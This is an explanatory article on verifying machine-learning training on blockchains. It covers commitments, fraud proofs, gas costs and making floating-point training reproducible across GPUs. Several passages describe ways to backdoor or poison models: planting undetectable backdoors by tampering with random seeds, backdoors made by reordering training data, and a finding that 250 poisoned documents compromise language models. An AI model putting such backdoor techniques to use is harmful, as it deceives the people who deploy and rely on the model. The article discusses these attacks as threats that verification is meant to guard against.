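# Verifying machine-learning training on a blockchain: deterministic arithmetic, fraud proofs, challenge periods and spot checks

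## Training as a computation that others can check

Verifying machine-learning training on a blockchain means getting the blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, to accept that someone trained a model exactly as they declared. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is the long computation that sets them. The blockchain cannot repeat that computation, because training a large model keeps many specialised processors busy for weeks, while a whole blockchain has roughly the computing power of one standard desktop computer, according to *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026). So any workable scheme has to rely on evidence much smaller than the computation itself.

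Most schemes involve a trainer, who runs the training and reports the resulting weights, and a challenger, who re-runs all or part of it and disputes the result if it is wrong. A referee that is trustworthy but has little computing power settles the dispute. On a blockchain, the referee is a program stored on the chain.

### A run as a chain of states

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the program takes a small batch of examples, runs the model on them and measures the error. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which a change would reduce that error, and hands the gradient to an optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights. The training state is everything the next step needs: the weights, the optimizer's own memory, the random seed and the position in the data. If F is the program for one step, the whole run is a repetition of

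S(t+1) = F(S(t), batch t).

The state should include the optimizer's memory because the next weight update depends on it. Suppose a model has a single weight of 1.0, and its optimizer keeps a running total of past gradients, currently 0.5. At each step, the optimizer multiplies the total by 0.9, adds the new gradient, and subtracts a tenth of the result from the weight. With a new gradient of 0.2, the total becomes 0.65 and the weight 0.935. Someone who resumed from the weight alone, with the total reset to zero, would get 0.98. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two such numbers for every weight, so its memory takes up twice as much space as the model.

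*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Gensyn, describes training as a state machine of this kind. Gensyn sells machine-learning computation on other people's machines. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) writes the step as the same function of weights, optimizer state and data batch. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) also saves the order of the batches and the state of the data augmentation (random changes to the examples, such as cropping an image), because a re-run would diverge from the original run without them.

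If F always returns the same output for the same input, the initial state and the batches completely determine the final weights. If two parties agree on S(0) but disagree on the final state, there must be a first step where they started from the same state and reported different results. The referee needs to examine only that step, or a small piece of it. In practice, honest machines often disagree in the last digits because different chips add numbers in different orders and round differently.

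A training run has a single correct result to compare with only if the parties fix the initial weights and the seed as well as the program. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two runs of the same procedure from different random initial weights end at different, equally valid models.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A model with 8 billion weights, stored at four bytes each, takes up 32 gigabytes, and the Adam optimizer's state adds another 64. This is too much data to put on a blockchain, so the schemes post hashes of it instead.

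A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A commitment uses these properties to bind the trainer to a large object before revealing it. The trainer posts the object's hash, and when the trainer later reveals the object, anyone can hash it and compare. A bare hash leaks some information, because anyone who guesses the object can check the guess against the hash. *ZKBoost* (2026), a scheme for proving the training of decision-tree models, therefore defines a commitment as c = Com(m; r), where m is the message and r is a random number that conceals it.

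A Merkle tree commits to many objects at once. Suppose a trainer saves four checkpoints, z1 to z4, each a copy of the training state after some step. The trainer hashes each one. Then it hashes the first two results together to get a, and the last two together to get b:

a = h(h(z1), h(z2)), b = h(h(z3), h(z4)), r = h(a, b).

Only the root r goes on the chain. To show later that z3 was one of the four checkpoints, the trainer supplies z3, the hash of z4, and a. The checker hashes z3, combines the result with the hash of z4 to get b, then combines a with b and checks that the result is r. Any change to z3 would have changed b and therefore r. The proof grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. For about a million, it contains twenty hashes, or 640 bytes, in addition to the checkpoint.

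### Blockchains, smart contracts and bonds

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) compares a blockchain to a bulletin board, a public log to which anyone can add messages and from which nobody can remove them. The computers that maintain the log, called nodes, run a protocol to agree on the order of the messages. Every reader sees the same finished record, and a valid message eventually gets in even if some nodes try to exclude it. This censorship resistance matters a great deal to a challenger who must post a challenge before a deadline.

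A smart contract is a program stored on the chain. Every node runs it identically, so no single operator can alter its result, but this duplication makes it expensive to run, and users pay for each operation in a unit called gas. A contract can also hold money, so a trainer may have to deposit a bond with it before starting work. If someone shows that the trainer cheated, the contract keeps some or all of the bond, a penalty usually called slashing.

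### The claim, and what it leaves open

With these pieces the claim takes an exact form:

> Running program F for T steps from the state S(0), with this dataset in this order and this seed, produces a state whose weights are W.

Public hashes fix every part of the training task. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a company that pays a provider to adapt an existing open model publishes such a task before any work begins. The task specifies the initial checkpoint, the dataset, the training policy, the number of steps and the metadata needed for a re-run. The provider then either carries out that task or deviates from it.

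Papers use the phrase "proof of training" for different claims. In *ZKBoost*, it means that the prover knows a dataset from which the declared algorithm produces the committed model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that the committed weights reach a stated loss (a measure of error) on text that an auditor picks. The paper acknowledges that the proof does not cover the backward pass that computes the gradients, so a model with a completely different training history would pass if it reached the stated loss.

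Even a proof of the full claim does not show that the data were clean. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, gives the example of a bank that suspects a lender of training on stolen customer records. An ordinary proof of training would certify every gradient step over those records and still be valid. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents compromised models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A trainer who declared a dataset containing those documents and trained on it faithfully would also pass any check of the arithmetic.

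The trainer also needs to declare the seed and the data order, and should not be able to choose them freely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets its owner change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. No efficient test can find this one, even given the weights and the training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers two simple families of model, not deep networks in general. They list three remedies: the verifier supplies the randomness, the trainer proves that it was sampled properly, or several servers generate it jointly. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) describes backdoors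 created only by reordering clean examples. With one flag-like trigger and an attacker who could see inside the model, this worked about as well as inserting malicious examples, but results were much weaker with another trigger.

The claim also doesn't show that the recipe was sensible. Nguyen and colleagues have a scientist post a "blueprint" of each run to a ledger before training, and they say their system checks the run against the blueprint, not how the scientist arrived at it. The ledger does keep rejected attempts, which helps a suspicious reader somewhat. A model trained exactly as declared can still be unsafe, because the declared procedure may itself produce dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. A verified run does give a safety evaluator a reliable account of where the weights came from.

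### Reasons to cheat, and people who need to know

Many cheats are ways to save money. A provider paid to run 10,000 steps can run only 8,000, or invent the record of the whole run. Su and colleagues test subtler cheats, which include dropping some of the microbatches (the slices into which a trainer divides each batch), reusing stale updates, and calculating at lower precision than the customer paid for. The resulting model may still look fine on a benchmark.

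Other trainers want to produce a different model from the one they promised. They can alter the data before it enters the program, flip labels, or push the gradients towards a chosen behaviour. Testing the finished model is a poor defence against this. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that outsources a loan classifier and tests it on held-out applications. The provider has hidden a backdoor in the classifier and sells applicants a way to get approved by changing a few digits. In one of the paper's constructions, nobody without the backdoor's secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.

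A third motive is reputation. Liu and Sharma are concerned about researchers who train on the test questions without saying so, or who falsely claim to have left certain data out.

The person who needs the assurance is often a client. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of an education start-up that pays a service to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to its own curriculum and later notices odd answers. Users of an open model are in a weaker position because they have no contract with the trainer. They can still hash the weights they downloaded and compare the result with the hash of the verified weights. People who can use a model only through a company's interface cannot do this. The hardest case is a smart contract that pays strangers for training, because it cannot notice odd answers as a client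 might and releases the money whenever its conditions are met.

### Four ways to check

The most direct approach is to run the training inside a smart contract. Every node then repeats every operation, so nobody has to trust the trainer or wait for a challenger. The cost limits this method to very small models.

An optimistic scheme accepts the trainer's result by default but allows a challenge period in which others can dispute it. If a challenger re-runs the training and gets a different answer, the two sides narrow their disagreement to one small operation, which the referee computes. Evidence that exposes the trainer is called a fraud proof. If no one disputes the run, the trainer does little extra work beyond hashing and storing checkpoints, but the result stays provisional until the challenge period ends, often for several days. The method also requires honest machines to get exactly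 the same results.

In a cryptographic scheme, the trainer supplies a short validity proof along with the weights. The referee can check the proof without repeating the training, so it can accept the result at once and needs no challenger. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself, and cite about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a 125-million-parameter network. These figures date from early 2025 and come from a company with a competing product.

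In the remaining approach, the verifier trusts the trainer to some degree and re-runs randomly chosen parts of the work. These spot checks take much less computation than repeating all the training, and they can tolerate small numerical differences between machines. However, they may miss a cheat, and are likely to do so when it affects only a few steps.

These approaches also differ in how many honest parties they need. Under an honest-majority assumption, more than half of the parties who check must be honest. Su and colleagues rely on a committee of this kind to carry out their audits. An honest-minority assumption requires only that at least one party checks the result and reports truthfully. Suppose five trainers run the same job and four collude on a wrong answer. A vote would accept that answer, but in a dispute the referee checks the operation on which the trainers disagree, and the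 honest trainer wins against all four. Arun and colleagues note that if all five lie, the referee exposes four of them and accepts the fifth's wrong answer. The honest party must also have the data, enough computing power to repeat the run, and a way to get its objection to the referee in time.

### What a chain adds to an ordinary judge

None of this strictly requires a blockchain. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the client hires an auditor, who retrains the model and finds the step where the trainer went wrong. The client can then refuse the model or sue, and a judge who can repeat a small part of the training can penalise the trainer for bad work or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer who does not hand over a requested hash in time fails the audit.

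A chain improves on this in three ways. Once the trainer has posted a commitment, nobody can secretly replace it, and no court has to decide whose log files are authentic. The contract also holds the fee and the bonds in advance and pays or slashes according to the outcome, even if the parties live in different countries and do not know each other's names. Finally, a chain provides public randomness. Nguyen and colleagues choose which segments to re-run from a value such as the hash of the next block, which does not exist until after the trainer has committed, so the trainer cannot prepare only the segments that will be inspected.

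A smart contract has two drawbacks as a referee: everything posted to an ordinary chain is public, and a contract can do far less computation than a judge with a computer. Arun and colleagues suggest that a contract could referee disputes in their design. Allen and colleagues doubt that it could do so directly, because the referee in that design has to hold the whole program and do large matrix multiplications.

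## The cost of running training inside a smart contract

Gas determines whether a smart contract could do the training itself. Ethereum charges a fixed amount of gas for each instruction and limits the gas a block can use, so anyone can calculate how many blocks a training computation would fill. The figures below are for Ethereum, but many other chains copy its instruction set, the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM).

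### Prices and limits in late 2026

The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Gas* lists the official gas costs and those planned for the next upgrade, Glamsterdam. In the EVM, a word is 32 bytes.

| Operation | Gas now | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Add two integers | 3 | 3 |
| Multiply two integers | 5 | 5 |
| Read or write a word of memory | 3 | 3 |
| Use w words of memory | 3w + w²/512 | same |
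| Hash w words (Keccak-256) | 30 + 6w | same |
| Write a new word to storage | 20,000 | 97,920 |
| Send any transaction | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Non-zero byte in a data-heavy transaction | 40 | 64 |

Storage costs thousands of times more than memory because it is permanent and every node has to keep it, while memory disappears when a contract call ends. A transaction also pays 2,100 gas the first time it accesses a storage slot.

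The arithmetic instructions listed in *Opcodes for the EVM* all work on 256-bit integers. None of them handle floating point, the usual number format for training. To add two floating-point numbers, a contract would have to unpack each into a sign, an exponent and a significand, align them, add, renormalise and round. That takes dozens of instructions and probably well over a hundred gas. The estimates below therefore assume integer training, which uses less gas.

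The Ethereum Foundation (2026) reported in February that a whole block could use at most 60 million gas, double the earlier limit of 30 million. A block arrives every 12 seconds. Since an upgrade in December 2025, a single transaction can use at most 16,777,216 gas (2^24). Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024) proposed this cap in *EIP-7825* so that one huge transaction could not slow down the nodes that check it, and noted that larger jobs would have to be split up.

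Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade should loosen the first limit. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026), the new prices are meant to allow roughly three times the present throughput, which requires making storage more expensive. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) has scheduled the upgrade for 15 December on Hoodi, a public test network, with a block limit of 200 million gas. Validators choose the limit on the main network, so the 200 million in The Defiant's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Enters Final Devnet Phase With 200M Gas-Limit Target* is a target.

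### A matrix product

Most of the work in training a neural network is matrix multiplication. Naively multiplying two 1000 by 1000 integer matrices would use over 3 billion gas, according to *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for checking machine-learning results on a blockchain. The figure comes from Agatha, an earlier Microsoft Research system.

At list prices, the product costs more than three billion gas. It needs a billion multiplications and about a billion additions, and each pair costs 8 gas, for a total of 8 billion. The additions alone cost three billion, which may be how that figure arose. For each pair, a plain program also has to load two numbers from memory (12 gas with the stack operations), advance two pointers (12) and run the loop (23). This brings the total to 55 gas per multiply-add, or 55 billion for the product.

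The two input matrices also fill two million words of memory at one number per word. The memory charge has a quadratic term, which brings it to 7.8 billion gas before any arithmetic. The transaction cap limits a single call to about 2.9 megabytes of memory, even if the call does nothing else.

A careful programmer could use much less gas than the plain loop does. Eight small integers fit in one 256-bit word, and one instruction can multiply all eight by the same number, which would cut the arithmetic to about a billion gas. The figure of "over 3 billion" is therefore about 18 times too low for the plain loop and too high for a well-packed program. Conway and colleagues' conclusion holds either way, since even a billion gas would fill about 17 blocks.

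### One training step of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and its smallest version has 117 million parameters by the original count. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of a training step at six operations per parameter per token: two for the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and four for the backward pass. A token is a word or a piece of one. For a step on 512 tokens:

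6 × 117,000,000 × 512 ≈ 3.6 × 10^11 operations, or 1.8 × 10^11 multiply-adds.

At 8 gas each, the step uses 1.4 trillion gas, which would fill about 24,000 blocks, or 3.3 days of Ethereum's entire capacity. With the plain loop's 55 gas, it would take 23 days. A useful run has many thousands of steps, usually on far more than 512 tokens each. Even a thousand of these small steps would take nine years at the lower gas rate. A limit of 200 million gas per block would shorten one step to a day.

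Nobody could buy that much block space anyway, because Ethereum raises its base fee by up to 12.5% after every full block. A hundred full blocks in a row, which take twenty minutes, would multiply the fee by about 130,000. The transaction cap would also split the step into at least 85,000 transactions, and the contract would have to keep intermediate results in storage between them. Saving the updated weights at the end of the step would take another four hours of full blocks, assuming eight weights per word and 5,000 gas to overwrite a word.

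By these numbers, a whole blockchain is far slower than the single desktop computer to which Akbari Nodehi and colleagues likened it. Sixty million gas every 12 seconds is enough for 625,000 multiply-adds per second, while an ordinary desktop processor does billions.

### Storing the weights

The 32 gigabytes of an 8-billion-weight model fill a billion words. Writing them to storage costs

1,000,000,000 × 20,000 = 2 × 10^13 gas,

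which is 333,000 full blocks, or 46 days. The optimizer's memory, if it is Adam, would add another 93 days. Under the planned price of 97,920 gas per word, the weights alone would take 68 days even with blocks of 200 million gas, so the upgrade makes this part of the job slower while it makes the arithmetic faster.

Storing data in contract code costs less, at 200 gas per byte today, and would cut the 46 days to about 15. But the data could not be changed afterwards, and training changes the weights at every step.

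### What people have trained on a chain

The models that people have trained in contracts are tiny. *Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris and Waggoner, 2019) describes a contract that holds a model and updates it whenever someone submits a labelled example. Their open-source version for Ethereum uses a perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers. To classify film reviews, a perceptron keeps one weight for each word in its vocabulary, adds up the weights of the words in the review and compares the total with a threshold. If the answer is wrong, it raises or lowers only those weights.

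The update suits the EVM well because a word either occurs or doesn't, so the update needs no multiplication and touches few weights. Correcting the model on a review with 20 distinct vocabulary words means overwriting 20 stored weights, which uses about 100,000 gas under the current gas schedule, plus 21,000 for the transaction. The arithmetic adds little. It also needs no separate check, but the quality of the examples remains uncertain. Harris and Waggoner propose several incentives for honest data. In one, contributors put down a deposit with each example and get it back if the model still agrees with their label some time later.

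Harris (2020) followed this with simulations of two other light models, naive Bayes and a nearest-centroid classifier. Neither needs gradients through many layers, and deep networks have not been trained on-chain. Kurtulmus and Daniel (2018) had already proposed a contract that offers a reward for a model, lets people train candidates on their own machines, and only scores the submitted models. Conway and colleagues reviewed this line of work and found that the proposals either handled only limited computations or gave too little technical detail. Their own system also keeps the machine-learning work off-chain.

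### What a contract can afford to check

A contract can easily store a commitment. Posting a 32-byte hash uses about 45,000 gas, mostly for the transaction and the storage slot. Hashing a 32-gigabyte model on the chain would take 6 billion gas, and sending it there would take over a trillion. The contract therefore has to work with hashes that the parties computed themselves and inspect small openings of them.

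Hashing a pair of 32-byte values takes 42 gas. Proving that a checkpoint belongs to a Merkle tree of a million checkpoints takes 20 such hashes, or 840 gas. Sending the hashes costs far more, at 40 gas per byte, and the whole transaction comes to about 50,000 gas.

In opML, the parties to a dispute narrow their disagreement to a single instruction of a simple processor, and the contract settles the dispute by emulating that instruction. Conway and colleagues arrange the processor's 4 gigabytes of memory as a Merkle tree with 27 levels and 32-byte leaves. The contract opens one leaf to read the instruction, may open a second to read or write data, and then recomputes the root. They say that this always fits in a feasible amount of gas but give no figure. The two openings take 1,728 bytes of proof and at most 81 hashes, so at the listed prices the step should cost about 100,000 gas, nearly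 all of it for data. A contract could check some 14 million such instructions for the price of the GPT-2 step.

A contract that redid a larger operation would soon hit the transaction cap. Multiplying two 128 by 128 matrices takes 2^21 multiply-adds, and at 8 gas each the arithmetic alone uses up the cap of 2^24 gas. The smallest version of GPT-2 works with matrices 768 numbers wide, and multiplying a 512 by 768 matrix by a 768 by 768 one would use 2.4 billion gas. These figures support Allen and colleagues' doubt that a contract could directly referee disputes that end in a large matrix multiplication.

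The last check on the list is a succinct validity proof. Groth16, a widely used proof system, relies on an elliptic-curve operation called a pairing. EVM Threat Models describes pairings as the fundamental on-chain operation for verifying such proofs. Ethereum has a built-in function for pairings on the BN254 curve, which costs 45,000 gas plus 34,000 per pair of points. Groth16 needs four pairs, so the pairings cost 181,000 gas. Each public input, such as a hash of the final weights, adds about 6,000, and the whole transaction comes to a little over 210,000. The gas cost is the same whether the proof covers one step or a million, but the trainer needs more computation to prove more steps. Conway and colleagues use this general kind of proof in their dispute procedure because one of the procedure's hand-over steps is too complex to compute under Ethereum's gas limits.

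That price depends on the BN254 curve. On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254 should be treated as insecure, even against attackers without a quantum computer. A trainer who could forge a Groth16 proof on that curve could get a contract to accept weights that no declared run produced. Ethereum also has built-in functions for a second curve, BLS12-381, but multiplying a point on it costs 12,000 gas, twice as much as on BN254, and existing contracts and proving tools would have to switch.

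Hardcoded gas amounts are a smaller risk. The Ethereum Foundation replayed past transactions under the Glamsterdam prices and found a small set of contracts that may break because they assume the old prices. A referee contract written that way could run out of gas during a valid challenge, and the false claim would stand if nobody could repair the contract before the deadline.

### Layer-2 chains

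A layer-2 chain runs transactions on its own machines and posts a record of them to Ethereum, which makes gas cheaper and more plentiful. An EVM-based layer 2 typically charges the same number of gas units for an addition or a multiplication, so the totals above still apply and only the price and capacity change. On a chain with a hundred times Ethereum's capacity, all of it used for training, the GPT-2 step would take 48 minutes at 8 gas per multiply-add, and a thousand steps would take 33 days. Arbitrum also accepts contracts compiled to WebAssembly, a general-purpose instruction format, and charges a fraction of one gas for simple arithmetic in them. This would make training small models much more practical, but it is still far from enough for current language models.

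Data is also cheaper on layer 2s, which post most of it in blobs, 128-kilobyte packages that Ethereum keeps for a few weeks and contracts cannot read. Each block can hold at most 21 blobs, so 32 gigabytes of weights would take up all of Ethereum's blob space for about a day and a half, compared with 46 days to write them to contract storage.

For the four kinds of check, a layer 2 mainly lowers fees, which matters most when a dispute takes many transactions. Training a model in a layer-2 contract brings back the problem of verifying the computation, because Ethereum's nodes do not repeat it. They rely on fraud proofs, as with Arbitrum and Optimism, or on validity proofs, so the check on the training is only as reliable as the layer 2's proof system.

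## Making floating-point training repeat bit for bit

In an optimistic scheme, the trainer and the challenger compare hashes, so two honest parties who run the same training must end with exactly the same bits. On ordinary hardware, their results usually differ. Most training runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), and a challenger with a different GPU model would get slightly different weights and therefore a completely different hash. The challenger would then accuse an honest trainer.

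### Why the order of a sum matters

Floating point stores a number as a sign, a significand (its leading digits) and an exponent, which sets the position of the point. Each format has a fixed number of bits for the significand, so it can hold only some numbers exactly, and the gaps between them widen as the numbers grow. FP16, a 16-bit format, keeps 11 significant bits. Its largest value is 65,504, and the next one down is 65,472. Every addition rounds its result to a value the format can hold.

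Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three FP16 numbers, a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503. FP16 can't represent that number, so the result rounds to −65,504 and the 1 is lost. Both answers follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Sums in training rarely cancel this completely, and adding the same numbers in two different orders usually gives results that differ only in the last digit or two, but one difference anywhere is enough to change a hash.

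A GPU adds in parallel, and the way it splits the work sets the order. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, trace this through a kernel, which is a program that runs on the GPU. Each thread adds up its own slice of the terms, then small groups of threads combine their subtotals, and finally the groups combine theirs. Two threads with four terms each would add eight numbers as

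(((x1 + x2) + x3) + x4) + (((x5 + x6) + x7) + x8),

while four threads with two terms each would compute

((x1 + x2) + (x3 + x4)) + ((x5 + x6) + (x7 + x8)).

Programmers choose the split for speed, often by letting software pick it. An autotuner times many versions of a kernel on the machine at hand and keeps the fastest. NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library cuBLAS picks a kernel based on the dimensions of the matrices, so a different batch size can change the order of additions. Some kernels let each thread add to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order can change even between two runs on the same GPU.

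Tensor cores, the units in NVIDIA GPUs that multiply small blocks of a matrix, sum their products in an order that software cannot change. Badash and colleagues worked out this order by feeding the cores carefully chosen inputs. In the Ampere generation, with 16-bit inputs, a core adds the first eight products to the running total and then the other eight. The later Hopper cores add all sixteen at once and keep one more bit while doing so. Both cut off the excess bits instead of rounding to the nearest value. Two generations can therefore produce different results even if the software gives them the same blocks in the same order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that NVIDIA does not officially document the summing order or the truncation.

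### Other sources of disagreement

Summation order is the largest cause, but *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several others and explains how Gensyn's library RepOps ("reproducible operators") removes each one.

Many processors can compute a × b + c with a single fused instruction that rounds once, whereas multiplying and then adding rounds twice. With three significant digits, for example, the product of 1.23 and 4.56, 5.6088, rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The fused instruction subtracts before rounding and gives 0.0088. Whether a compiler fuses a given operation depends on the hardware, so the same program can give different results on different machines. RepOps avoids this by never fusing.

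Subnormal numbers are so close to zero that a floating-point format can store them only at reduced precision. Ordinary processors (CPUs) and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default, but Apple GPUs replace them with zero. RepOps replaces them with zero everywhere because its results must match on every machine, including those that can't keep them.

To average a gradient over three machines, a CPU divides by three, while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded value of one third. The results can differ in the last digit, so RepOps always multiplies. Results for functions such as the exponential and the sine also vary between maths libraries, and Gensyn's *Introducing REE* mentions correctly rounded versions of the key ones.

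Random numbers can cause much larger differences. Training uses them to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and, in many models, switch off random parts of the network (dropout). Srivastava and colleagues generated random numbers from the same seed on several NVIDIA GPUs, using the popular machine-learning framework PyTorch. The GPUs produced identical values for requests of up to 40,960 numbers. The oldest GPU returned different values at 40,961, and another did at 69,633. They avoided this by generating longer lists in pieces of at most 40,960. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result doesn't depend on how the GPU divides the work.

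The remaining differences come from using many machines. Ordinary data loaders supply examples in an order that depends on the number of GPUs. The GPUs then add up their gradients, usually with NVIDIA's NCCL library, which selects a method based on the size of the data and the layout of the network.

### Determinism is not enough

Donaghy and colleagues call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and bitwise reproducible if it also gives that result on different hardware. Frameworks usually offer only determinism. According to Yang and colleagues, PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees this only within one release on one platform. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) cites the documentation of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, which does not guarantee bitwise reproducibility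 between GPU architectures.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical weights, but the weights differed between types, and the distance between them kept growing as training went on.

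A small difference grows because each training step starts from the result of the one before. If two machines disagree in the last digit of one weight, they get slightly different predictions and gradients in the next step, which change many other weights. Each step also adds new rounding differences. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes the same build-up in scientific computing and says the sensitivity of deep learning is sometimes extreme. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of the initial parameters can lead to a vastly different final model.

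The effect is stronger in the low-precision formats that make training cheaper. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format for 200 steps, separately on an AMD GPU and an NVIDIA GPU, using each vendor's standard kernels. The training losses on the two GPUs differed from the first step onward. On web text, the median gap was 0.75% and the largest was 13%. On source code, the median was 1.19% and the largest was 20%.

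A blockchain contract that compares hashes can't tell a rounding difference from fraud, because a hash doesn't show how far apart two models are. Narrowing the dispute to the first operation where the two sides differ wouldn't help. That difference would be an honest rounding, and the referee would penalise whichever side had hardware unlike its own. The parties could compare the weights directly and accept small differences, but Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could hide a harmful change within the tolerance.

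### Fixing the order: RepOps

The direct solution is to make every machine add in the same order. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) describes an open-source library from Microsoft Research that does this and also enforces correct rounding. Arun and colleagues, who credit RepDL as the first open-source implementation of the idea, extended it in RepOps to cover the Llama family of language models.

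Their matrix product shows how much parallel work can survive. To multiply an M × K matrix A by a K × N matrix B, the program runs three loops:

```
for i = 0 to M-1:          # any order
  for j = 0 to N-1:        # any order
    sum = 0
    for k = 0 to K-1:      # fixed order
      sum = sum + A[i][k] * B[k][j]
    C[i][j] = sum
```

Only the inner loop adds numbers together, so only that loop has to run in sequence. The outer loops produce M × N separate sums, which the GPU can compute in any order. Multiplying two 1024 by 1024 matrices takes about a million of these sums, enough to keep a GPU busy, but smaller matrices leave more of it idle. Arun and colleagues measured an overhead of around 200% for matrices 256 wide. For large matrices, the overhead settled at about 35% on an NVIDIA T4 and 60 to 70% on an RTX 3090.

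The table shows how much longer whole models took with RepOps than with PyTorch using NVIDIA's optimised operators. Gensyn, which makes RepOps, took these measurements itself. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights.

| Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
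| Llama-1B, training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama-1B, training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama-8B, LoRA fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

Training takes 1.67 times as long with a 67% overhead and nearly five times as long with a 374% overhead. Arun and colleagues attribute part of the spread to the T4's smaller memory and bandwidth. They also hadn't optimised several operations that DistilBERT needs and Llama doesn't.

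This version of RepOps had two serious limits. It supported only FP32, the 32-bit format, because fixing the order of operations makes results repeat only if every machine also rounds each operation the same way. GPUs follow IEEE 754 much more consistently in FP32 than in shorter formats. RepOps also supported only single-GPU runs, and few useful models are trained on one GPU.

The first limit also means that comparisons with FP32 training understate the slowdown for most large models. These models train in 16-bit or shorter formats on tensor cores, and a trainer who switches to RepOps loses that speed as well. Gensyn's later figures for Open-1B include this loss and show much higher overheads.

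Another possible fixed order is a balanced tree, which adds neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For 1,024 terms, the longest chain of dependent additions is 10 steps, compared with 1,023 when terms are added one after another. Yang and colleagues built this order into the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. On two NVIDIA GPUs, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of the speed they reached with a free order, and five ran faster. They also report that DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, has a training stack that is deterministic from end to end, with a matrix library that matches or beats the standard method in most cases. A fixed order can therefore add little running time. However, these systems aim at repeatable results within one family of hardware, and a challenger with an AMD or Apple chip would still get different bits wherever the chips round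 differently.

### Recording the rounding instead

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add in its own order and then remove the differences. The method works as follows, with the auditor in the role of the challenger:

1. The trainer computes the output of each layer in FP64, a 64-bit format, in both the forward and the backward pass.
2. It rounds every number in that output to the nearest FP32 value.
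3. For every number it writes "down", "up" or "ignore" in a log.
4. The challenger does the same computation on another GPU. Where its own rounding went the opposite way from the log, it copies the trainer's direction.

Both parties then start the next layer from identical numbers, so differences can't build up.

Rounding alone removes nearly all of the differences, because two GPUs computing in FP64 usually differ only in digits that FP32 drops. It fails when a number lies almost exactly halfway between two FP32 values. If the FP32 values were the whole numbers, for example, a trainer that got 7.4999 would round to 7, while a challenger that got 7.5001 would round to 8. With the log entry "down", the challenger would take 7 instead.

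The trainer logs "ignore" when a number is within a threshold τ of the value it rounds to, because logging a direction there could cause an error. Suppose the trainer gets 7.0001 and the challenger gets 6.9999. Both round to 7, but the trainer rounds down and the challenger rounds up. If the trainer logged "down", the challenger would round 6.9999 down to 6.

Let the gap between neighbouring FP32 values be 1, and suppose that the two GPUs never differ by more than d. Then τ has to be at least d, or the challenger will sometimes "correct" a number that was already right. It also has to be below ½ − d, or the log will miss some numbers near the midpoint that the two GPUs could round differently. Within that range a larger τ is better, because more log entries are "ignore" and the log compresses better.

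Srivastava and colleagues set τ separately for each kind of layer. They gave a layer random inputs on two types of GPU, collected the cases where the two rounded to different values, and searched for the largest threshold that would still have recorded all of them. This threshold was 0.305 of the gap for a convolution (the main operation in image models), 0.465 for a linear layer and 0.499 for the normalisation layers, which rescale numbers and involve little summing. Because these thresholds come from samples, an honest trainer can fail the check if an untested GPU differs by more. Arun and colleagues similarly object that nothing guarantees that the errors stay within the extra digits.

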